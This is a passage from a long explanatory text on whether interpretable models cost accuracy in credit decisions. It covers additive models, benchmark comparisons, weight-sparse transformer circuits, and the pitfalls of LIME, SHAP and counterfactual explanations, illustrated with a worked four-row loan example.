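| Low | Long | 0.80 | 0.8375 |
| High | Long | 0.70 | 0.6625 |
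| Low | Short | 0.75 | 0.7125 |
| High | Short | 0.50 | 0.5375 |

Every prediction is off by 0.0375, because the additive model cannot represent the extra risk of having high debt and a short history together. At the bank's threshold of 0.60, the simplification changes none of the four decisions. At a threshold of 0.52, the additive model would approve the applicants in the last row, whom the original model would refuse.

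The squared-error penalty that the bank used in training also rises only slightly, from an average of about 0.2019 for the original table to about 0.2033 for the additive model. Even the original table has a penalty because nobody can know which individuals will repay. In a test on 500 loans, chance alone would typically shift the comparison by about as much as this increase.

An analyst can remove the error by adding a term for the pair of features. The term would subtract 0.0375 in the first and last rows and add 0.0375 in the other two. People can still read such a term as a chart with two axes, so many modern additive models include a few pairs. A model with 30 features that used all 435 pairs would be hard to read. The explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, learns its curves from many small trees but presents them as ordinary charts.

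Reading a model can help people catch dangerous errors, as a case from medicine shows. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable system trained on the same data had learned the rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home.

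Accuracy scores had hidden the error because the test patients had received the same intensive care. Asthma was associated with survival among them, so a model that had learned the pattern scored better. The researchers could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, and preferred a less accurate logistic regression. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) later fitted additive models with pairwise interactions to the pneumonia data. The charts showed the asthma pattern plainly, and experts could correct that one term without changing the rest of the model. The correction would make the model safer but might lower its measured accuracy.

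Recognising the error still required knowing that asthma is dangerous. A chart of how repayment varies with postcode would be just as readable, but a loan officer might not know whether the pattern in it was an error.

### What the comparisons have measured

Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every method extensively and carried out 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This supports Rudin's view, although an additive model may still fall short of the best black box on some data sets.

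*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa and colleagues, 2026) covers more methods and far more data, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. It compares them only with one another, so it does not measure the gap to black boxes. On the 137 data sets where the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best. On the 79 that required a yes-or-no answer, as the bank's problem does, no method was consistently best. A data set's size, class balance and complexity did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several.

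The same study found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train than standard methods, a difference it calls an "interpretability tax". A few extra hours of computing would hardly matter to a bank that retrains its model once a month.

Newer black boxes have raised the standard that readable models have to meet. One kind, the tabular foundation model, is a neural network trained in advance to work with tables in general. Given past cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcome of a new case without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested one called TabICLv2 against other methods on 386 classification data sets from four collections. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions. CatBoost is a widely used black box that combines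 many small trees.

| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The explainable boosting machine ranges from 0.1 points ahead of CatBoost to 2 points behind it, which agrees fairly well with Kruschel and colleagues. It is between 1.4 and 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not. These results count against that claim, though not decisively, because the collections mix noisy problems with cleaner ones. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited every training set to 1,600 rows, and a bank has many more loans than that. With more data, the gap might be larger or smaller.

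They propose a method to narrow the gap. It fits one linear rule to the foundation model's predictions across the whole data set. For each new applicant, it finds up to 400 past cases that the foundation model represents as most similar to hers and fits a second linear rule to the errors that remain on those cases. It then adds the two rules together, and the terms of the combined rule add up exactly to the applicant's score. This method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. However, the rule does not show why the foundation model treated those cases as similar. A feature with no weight in the applicant's rule may still have affected which cases the method used to fit it.

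Part of the dispute is about what counts as interpretable. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that sparsity, meaning the use of few features or a small tree, almost always costs some accuracy. They deny that interpretability in general does. They describe the training of an interpretable model as a search for the lowest value of

average prediction penalty + C × interpretability penalty

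where C sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up for a more readable model. Suppose the interpretability penalty is the number of end points, or leaves, in a decision tree. A tree with 20 leaves has an average prediction penalty of 0.200, and a tree with eight leaves has 0.215. If C is 0.001, the totals are 0.220 and 0.223, and the computer chooses the larger tree. If C is 0.002, they are 0.240 and 0.231, and it chooses the smaller one.

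The distinction between sparsity and interpretability is fair for an auditor who has a week to study 30 charts. An applicant reading a letter may only be able to follow a model with three or four features. For her, any accuracy lost by making the model sparse is lost by making it interpretable. Rudin could therefore be right about the auditor's model and Breiman about the applicant's, even for the same loans.

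Comparisons of accuracy also tend to assume that people understand simpler models better. Bell and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in two public-policy settings in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They measured understanding with objective tasks, such as predicting a model's output, and also asked people how well they thought they understood the model. They found that black-box models could be as understandable as supposedly interpretable ones. They suggest this is partly because more information about a model can confuse people. A bank could therefore give up accuracy for a simpler model that its staff understand no better.

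Different readers may also prefer different models. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained 92 additive models to predict demand for shared bicycles. The models were about equally accurate but differed in how many features they used and how detailed their curves were. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm adapted the model to some participants individually, and they ended up with a variety of models. But personalization did not significantly affect the quality of people's insights or how well they felt they understood. With only five features, most of the models may already have been easy enough to read.

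### Training a large network to be readable

An additive model cannot write a letter or answer a question. Language models do this with transformers, neural networks in which each neuron usually connects to a great many others. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the network neuron by neuron does not reveal how it works. (Making a language model's written answers easier to follow is a different problem and can have an accuracy cost of its own.)

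Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the network itself more readable. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections, to be zero. After the usual weight update at each training step, they kept the largest weights in each block and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has few connections.

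The researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of the network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks that each require the model to choose between two possible continuations of some code. One task is to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a search procedure switches off as many parts of the network as it can while keeping the model's error below a set level. It switches a part off by fixing its activity at the average for the training data. The parts that remain are the circuit, and the number of connections between them is its size.

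These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well overall. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

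A small diagram can still mislead, so the researchers tested the circuits. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, but did it badly with only the circuit switched off. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a mistake before seeing it is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

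Making a model of a given size sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and more interpretable.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If a dense model cost €1 million to train, a comparable sparse one might cost between €100 million and €1 billion. The researchers also spent about a working day interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely.

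Gao and colleagues did not manage to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They suggest building a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn what mechanisms to look for in larger networks. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activity of the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other type of mark.

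Circuits for 20 chosen tasks do not show how much of the whole network people can read. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined weights one at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They counted the weight as interpretable only if the rule also worked on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed, as did about 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

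All four of those models were small. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, includes weight-sparse training among the methods for building interpretable networks but still lists scalability as an open problem. A bank that wants a capable language model to draft its letters cannot yet choose one whose workings its staff can understand.

### Measuring the cost on one's own task

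The bank can choose either an interpretable model or a black-box model for its loans. It can measure how much performance it would give up for interpretability by running both on its own loan data, but it can't work this out from averages over other people's data.

Before fitting any model, the bank should set aside its most recent loans for a final test and decide how much performance it would give up for a readable model. Setting this limit early prevents anyone from adjusting it later to suit a model they prefer. Its analysts then run several strong black boxes, including boosted trees such as CatBoost and a tabular foundation model. If these all score about the same, a readable model has a good chance of matching them.

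The analysts next fit an additive model with a few pairwise interactions, an optimized decision tree and a scorecard. They should tune these as much as the black boxes, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in tuning. People who know lending should read the results and look for patterns like the one for asthma. If they find faults in the data, the analysts should correct them and refit every model, including the black boxes, which may also improve.

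The bank should wait until then to use the loans it set aside. Suppose the best black box predicts 8,240 of 10,000 such loans correctly and the additive model predicts 8,190, a gap of 0.5 percentage points. The two models disagree on 400 loans, of which the black box gets 225 right and the additive model 175. If the models were equally good, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 40, so the gap of 50 is probably real. The true gap is plausibly between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points.

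The bank should convert the gap into money, because its mistakes do not all cost the same. Of the additive model's 50 extra mistakes, suppose ten are approvals of people who default, at €3,000 each, and 40 are refusals of people who would have repaid, at €300 each. The total is €42,000, or €4.20 per loan tested. This is only an estimate for future applicants, since the bank does not know whether the people it refused in the past would have repaid. It should also check which applicants the extra mistakes affect, because a gap of half a point on average could be five points for self-employed people.

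The bank can compare the €4.20 with the black box's other costs, such as producing post-hoc explanations, checking that the notices match the model, and missing faults that a reader would have caught. It should also test whether the readable model helps the people who read it. The bank already has loan officers look for planted errors in applications, and it can run that test with each model. If the officers find just as many errors with the black box, giving up accuracy for the additive model hasn't helped them, though it may still help the auditor.

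In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz give two conditions for a genuine trade-off. The two goals cannot both be met, and the choice must be hard, with each option better in some respects and neither clearly better overall. If the additive model stays within the bank's limit and its readers do better with it, the choice is easy. They also argue that some apparent trade-offs can be settled without moral judgements once people specify exactly where and why they will use the model. That is plausible for a scientist choosing a model to generate hypotheses, but less so for a lender whose additive model exceeds the limit. The bank would pay most of the €4.20, while much of the benefit would go to applicants who want to contest a refusal. Someone at the bank therefore has to decide how much that benefit is worth, record the reasons, and repeat the comparison when a stronger black box appears.

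## Explaining a model that people cannot read

If the bank chooses the black box after the comparison, it has to write letters about decisions that its own staff cannot trace. It will need a separate program that feeds inputs to the model, records the outputs and builds an explanation from them. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual search are widely used methods for this.

The four-row loan table can stand in for the black box, so anyone can check the results by hand. The program can query the estimate for any row but cannot read the table itself. The refused applicant has high debt and a short credit history, and her estimate is 0.50, below the bank's threshold of 0.60.

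### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model that imitates the black box near that case. The linear model can do this well even if it imitates the black box poorly as a whole, much as a flat map works for a town but not for the globe.

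The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case by switching off features at random. In a text it deletes words, and in a photograph it greys out patches. It asks the black box for its output on each copy, then looks for the simple model g that gives the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black box's output for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues impose by capping the number of features that g may use.

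With the loan table, switching off a feature can mean changing high debt to low or a short history to long, which gives four versions of the applicant. Suppose her unaltered record has a weight of 1, each version with one change ½, and the version with both changes ¼. The best linear model then has coefficients of −0.20 for high debt and −0.15 for a short history. If all four versions count equally, the coefficients are −0.175 and −0.125. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards the applicant alone, they approach −0.25 and −0.20. Whoever runs the program has to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be, because the right width can't be determined from the table.

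LIME can still catch serious faults that high accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted internet posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

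### Shapley values: dividing the gap from a reference

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them as the basis for SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for some reference. The program starts at the reference, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order affects these changes, the program averages each feature's change over every possible order.

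Feature i therefore receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For the refused applicant, take low debt and a long history as the reference, with an estimate of 0.80.

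| Order | Change from high debt | Change from short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.80 to 0.70, or −0.10 | 0.70 to 0.50, or −0.20 |
| History first | 0.75 to 0.50, or −0.25 | 0.80 to 0.75, or −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.30, the whole gap. The 0.15 that appears only when both problems occur together is split evenly between them.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up one share per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares and the baseline must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate these conditions. For example, the shares of −0.20 and −0.15 above add up to −0.35, although the gap is only 0.30. Lundberg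 and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, which helps in practice because a model with 30 features has more than a billion sets S.

Their proof does not determine which reference to use. Suppose the refused applicant is compared with someone who has high debt and a long history, whose estimate is 0.70. Debt now receives 0, because both people have the same debt, and history receives −0.20. If the reference is instead the average estimate for all four rows, 0.6875, debt receives about −0.106 and history about −0.081. All of these results are valid, but they answer different questions, such as why the bank refused her but not its best customers, or why it refused her but not someone equally indebted.

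### Counterfactual search: looking for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as training turned around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model. Their search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant, looking for an altered applicant x′ that gives the lowest value of

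λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target output y′, and the second penalizes distance from the real applicant x. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The 30-feature applicant in the refusal notice has debts of €11,000, a three-year history and an estimate of 0.50. Suppose her estimate rises steadily to 0.60 as her debts fall to €8,000, and each €4,000 change counts as one unit of distance. When λ is 75, the best compromise cuts her debts by €1,500 and raises her estimate to only 0.55. When λ is 375, the cut is €2,700. When λ is 3,750, it is €2,970, which brings her estimate almost to the 0.60 threshold.

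To compare euros with years, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the middle value. If that is €4,000 for debt and three years for credit history, cutting debt by €3,000 counts as 0.75 and adding three years of history counts as 1, so the search selects the smaller change, paying off debt. If most applicants have similar debts and the deviation is only €2,000, the same cut in debt counts as 1.5 and the search selects waiting three years.

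The experiment with law students shows how much the choice of distance measure affects the explanations. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and the search looked for the smallest changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, it proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. With a distance based on the median deviation, it left the grades unchanged and changed the exam scores to plausible values. It also changed the race of the two Black students among the five shown to white, showing that the network's prediction depended on race.

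A search may also miss the smallest change that would lead to approval. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that finding the closest counterfactual is computationally hard for ensembles such as random forests and for most single models, though not for decision trees. Most programs use shortcuts that find a valid counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest one.

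### Someone has to choose

Either low debt (0.75) or a long history (0.70) would have got the refused applicant her loan. With the Shapley values included, she has four or five explanations, all correct. One attributes the refusal mostly to her debt, another attributes it to her history alone, and a third implies that she should wait. Someone at the bank decides which one she reads, often by accepting the software's default setting.

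Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual and prove that no method can have every property people might want, so better mathematics will not remove the need to choose. In their example, a program deciding where to take a friend on a freezing day chooses the mountain if she likes skiing and the cinema otherwise. A friend who likes reading goes to the cinema. She would have gone to the mountain if she had liked skiing, but it would be misleading to tell her that she went to the cinema because she likes reading, since she would also have gone there if she had liked climbing instead. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can both always find some part of a person's situation and guarantee that any change to that part would change the result.

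### Explanations that do not match the model

LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the black box, and it can be wrong even about the case it was built for. With the weights of 1, ½ and ¼, it gives the refused applicant 0.517 instead of 0.50, and someone with low debt and a long history 0.867 instead of 0.80. On a real model, analysts can find such errors by comparing the surrogate with the black box on altered copies they did not use to fit it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no linear model will fit if the black box bends sharply near the case, and they suggest showing users a measure of the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty of its own.

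Sometimes an explanation is wrong because of a fault in the software. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report that when a model predicts a quantity, the standard LIME program stores two copies of its results, one with all the signs reversed. The reversed copy has the more obvious label, and an analyst who reads it will report features that raised the prediction as having lowered it, and vice versa. They caught the error while developing their own code, which now checks for it by running LIME on a model whose output always rises with one feature and confirming that the feature's sign is positive.

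Researchers have also invented many automatic measures of an explanation's quality, but some don't work. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling their values, then checked whether each measure scored the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which works well, did so 98 per cent of the time. It replaces random groups of features with average values and checks whether the black box's output changes as the explanation implies. Infidelity worked when the damage was noise, but it scored the intact explanation above a shuffled one only 35 per cent of the time. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating the credit on few features scored the intact version higher less than half the time at every level of damage, so a team that uses them to choose an explanation may choose a damaged one.

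### Methods that disagree, and applicants who could not exist

When two methods name different features, they may be measuring different things. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict random numbers from 20 random features. SHAP showed that the model used many of the features. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the model does on new data, showed that none of them mattered. Both results were right, because the model relied on features that did not help it predict new data. Disagreement is more worrying when both results are supposed to measure the same thing. For example, LIME can give a different main reason when its neighbourhood width changes, which means the reason depends on the setting.

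Correlated features cause a different kind of error. To find out what a short credit history contributes, a program may combine a 22-year-old's age with another applicant's 30-year history. No such person exists, so the model had no similar examples to learn from, and its output may be nonsense. Molnar and colleagues point out that Shapley values and several other methods rely on such combinations when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee's usual shortcut for filling in missing values assumes that the features are independent.

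Selbæk and Hammer used artificial data to measure how much correlated features distort partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature varies. They tried to reproduce the model by adding the curves together, then let a regression stretch or shrink each curve to improve the match. The regression hardly helped when the features were independent. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, it improved the match by 59 per cent for a neural network but by only 4 per cent for a random forest. They suspect, but did not test, that the neural network produces extreme outputs for impossible combinations of features, while the forest's outputs stay within the range it learned. The comparison needs only one extra regression, so an analyst can use it as a warning sign after learning what gain is normal for that type of model.

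### Why an attribution does not tell an applicant what to change

A reader who sees −0.175 next to her debt will probably conclude that paying it off would add 0.175 to her estimate, when it would add 0.25. When she is compared with the reference that has equally high debt, her debt receives 0, and she might conclude that it played no part, even though paying it off would still add 0.25 and get her the loan.

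Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a baseline group. A method is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each share depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks, both meet these conditions.

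A model with a single feature, income, shows the problem with these properties. If the applicant's estimate is 0.50 and the average is 0.65, completeness requires income's share to be −0.15. One model's estimate might rise as soon as she earns a little more, while another's might fall over the next €5,000 before rising. Income's share is −0.15 in both, so she cannot tell from that number whether a pay rise would help her.

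The theorem concerns anyone who uses only the attribution to decide between two such possibilities. Let specificity be the chance of correctly concluding that the estimate rises when it does, and sensitivity the chance of correctly concluding that it falls when it does, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "falls" achieves 0 and 1. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better. This result requires a model type flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than further away, such as ordinary neural networks.

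This guarantee concerns the worst case, and attribution methods could do better on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of their data sets and used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to chance. Even for a family of very simple curves that the theorem does not cover, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

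The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial research that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a trial's results, but a value near zero does not show that.

They propose stating the question exactly and running the model to answer it. To learn what would help one applicant, the bank can try 20 nearby values for each of the model's 30 features, changing one feature at a time. That takes 600 runs, or six seconds at a hundredth of a second each. This search will miss changes that help only in combination, but whatever it finds will accurately describe the model's behavior. Attributions are still useful for measuring how a gap is divided among features, and a developer can use them to decide where to look first.

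### Explanations chosen to suit the provider

The theorem does not apply to counterfactuals, but a provider can choose which ones to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, January 2026) describes a lender who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies after two years and succeeds. But the lender had also found that her first application would have been accepted if she had been a man. He had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so he should have shown her this one.

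Hinns and colleagues define a cherry-picked counterfactual as one that does not come first under the provider's real ranking of the candidates. An auditor sees only the ranking the provider discloses, and the provider can choose which ranking to disclose after seeing the results. In one set of candidates, the counterfactual with the fewest changes altered the applicant's gender. The provider could instead claim to rank by overall distance, a reasonable rule that puts a counterfactual with no change in gender first.

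Even an auditor with the code may miss the deception. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to minimize the number of changes but secretly avoided changing sex, marital status and relationship. The first ten cases in a census data set showed no sign of this. In eight of the first 100, the provider had passed over a better explanation.

Random variation also makes a restricted search harder to detect. The researchers repeatedly ran an honest search and one that was forbidden to change some features, using different random starting numbers, and compared them in 100 pairs. In 25 pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average, so it looked better by the usual measure. This can happen because the program they used stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, and forbidding some features can keep it from making pointless changes.

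Hinns and colleagues describe a cruder trick from earlier research. A model discriminated against real people but not when given the unrealistic copies of their data that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations showed no bias.

Since detection is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues would limit the provider's freedom by having it declare the method, the ranking, the random starting numbers and the amount of computing before it produces any explanations. Ideally, banks would share one standard. This is sound advice, but an auditor who reproduces every letter still cannot know what the bank tried before it declared its method. As Wachter and colleagues note, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. An auditor who wants to know whether sex affects decisions should therefore change sex directly in thousands of records.

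### Counterfactuals that expire, and a card that says when

An accurate counterfactual can fail because the applicant's other circumstances change while she acts on it. In its notice, the bank promises approval if she has a six-year credit history "with everything else the same". She will need three years to build that history, and she will be three years older by then, so not everything else will be the same.

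*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) lists what people tend to assume about counterfactual advice. In its example, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account to increase it to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that saving more than $14,000 could not hurt, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that people much like her would get the same advice. With a complex model, all three assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is correct.

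Their remedy, proposed in June 2026, is an explanation card, which adds a plain statement of when the explanation holds. They built one from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice holds for any larger sum as long as she does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in her job or the number of her dependants might. The card also identifies the similar applicants who would get the same advice.

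The card gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Together, these limits form a box around the counterfactual inside which the model always approves. For a decision tree, the provider can read the limits off the branches. For a black box, the bank could test thousands of random applicants inside a proposed box. One refusal would show that the box is too big, but even if the model approved every applicant tested, it might still refuse others inside the box.

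Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP that helps doctors judge whether a plot shows how changing a feature would affect the prediction. A doctor might see that age contributes −0.22 to the predicted heart risk of a 43-year-old patient and about zero for patients of 53, and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of their examples, the prediction fell with age because changing the age also changed the contributions of other features. The card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age only if the band is narrow.

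The cards rightly assign the work to the bank, which can query its model, rather than to the applicant, who cannot. They do not make every explanation usable, and a card may show only that the advice is too fragile to follow. A provider could also attach an accurate card to a cherry-picked counterfactual. A box describes only the current model, so the bank would have to honour it for a stated period or warn the applicant that retraining may change the answer.

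### Rebuilding the black box from its explanations

Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining black boxes, when the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. People reading the explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

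Selbæk and Hammer measured how much the explanations leave out. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they plotted each feature's share in the training cases against the feature's value and averaged the points into a curve. For a new case, they read the value off each curve and added the values up. They fitted only the overall level, so a good result had to come from the explanations.

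They scored the results by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. For loans, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to one who defaulted. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
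| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these figures are some evidence against Rudin's view. The additive model is somewhat less accurate than the black box, and the explanations of the black box carry nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model does. A bank could therefore keep the black box and explain it with little loss of information.

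The figures show that the explanations contain a lot of information, but they are weaker evidence about any one letter. AUC measures how well the rebuilt predictor ranks real outcomes, not how closely it matches the black box. On how closely they matched, SHAP recovered about 80 per cent of the variation in the black box's outputs and LIME recovered 54 per cent. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining lead to interactions between features, which curves for single features cannot convey. The explanations therefore omit the interactions that the bank chose the black box for.

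Without the extra 0.15 deducted for having both problems, the refused applicant's estimate would be 0.65 and she would get the loan. SHAP divides that 0.15 between the two features, and the resulting values, −0.175 and −0.125, do not show that there was an extra deduction. An additive model cannot represent the extra risk either, but its explanation would at least describe its decision exactly.

Selbæk and Hammer also left out one data set, because one model's reconstruction was so bad that it dominated every average. That was reasonable for comparing methods on average, but the average would not help an applicant whose bank used that model. They accept that a fidelity score cannot settle questions about auditing or contesting decisions. On those questions, Rudin's objection still applies to letters that rely on attributions. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the bank has checked,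 because a counterfactual is a narrow claim about the model that is either true or false.

### Checks before showing anyone an explanation

1. Fit a readable model to the same data. Molnar and colleagues count the needless use of complex models among the common mistakes, and a good readable model makes most of this list unnecessary.
2. Write down the question that the explanation has to answer. If the reader wants to know what to change, give her a counterfactual and leave the attributions out.
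3. Before producing any explanations, record the method, the reference, the distance, the random starting numbers and the rule for breaking ties. Give a copy to someone outside the team.
4. Run the software on a model with a known answer. On the four-row table, with the best row as the reference, SHAP should return −0.175 and −0.125, minus signs included.
5. Repeat each explanation with new random numbers and other reasonable settings. If the main reason changes, do not present it as the main reason.
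6. Compare any surrogate with the black box on altered copies that played no part in fitting it, especially copies near the bank's threshold.
7. Feed a shuffled explanation to any automatic quality measure, and drop the measure if it prefers the shuffled one.
8. Read through 20 of the artificial applicants that the program created. If several could not exist, look for correlated features and vary them together.
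9. Run the model again to confirm every statement about what a change would do.
10. Vary whatever is likely to change while the applicant follows the advice, such as her age, income and address, and print the limits within which the advice holds.
11. Search for counterfactuals that change sex, age or other protected characteristics, and send them to the auditor even when the letter uses a different one.

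## Judging the reasoning and answers that language models write

The bank's notice invites refused applicants to report anything relevant that the program did not use. Some will send long letters about seasonal work or a divorce, which the 30-feature model cannot read. Suppose the bank has a language model read each letter, write a page of reasoning, and then recommend whether to approve the loan. The page looks like an explanation of the recommendation, produced without LIME or a counterfactual search.

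A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The model generates the answer from both the prompt and this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer. A post-hoc explanation cannot, because it is written after the answer. But the model might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it had written.

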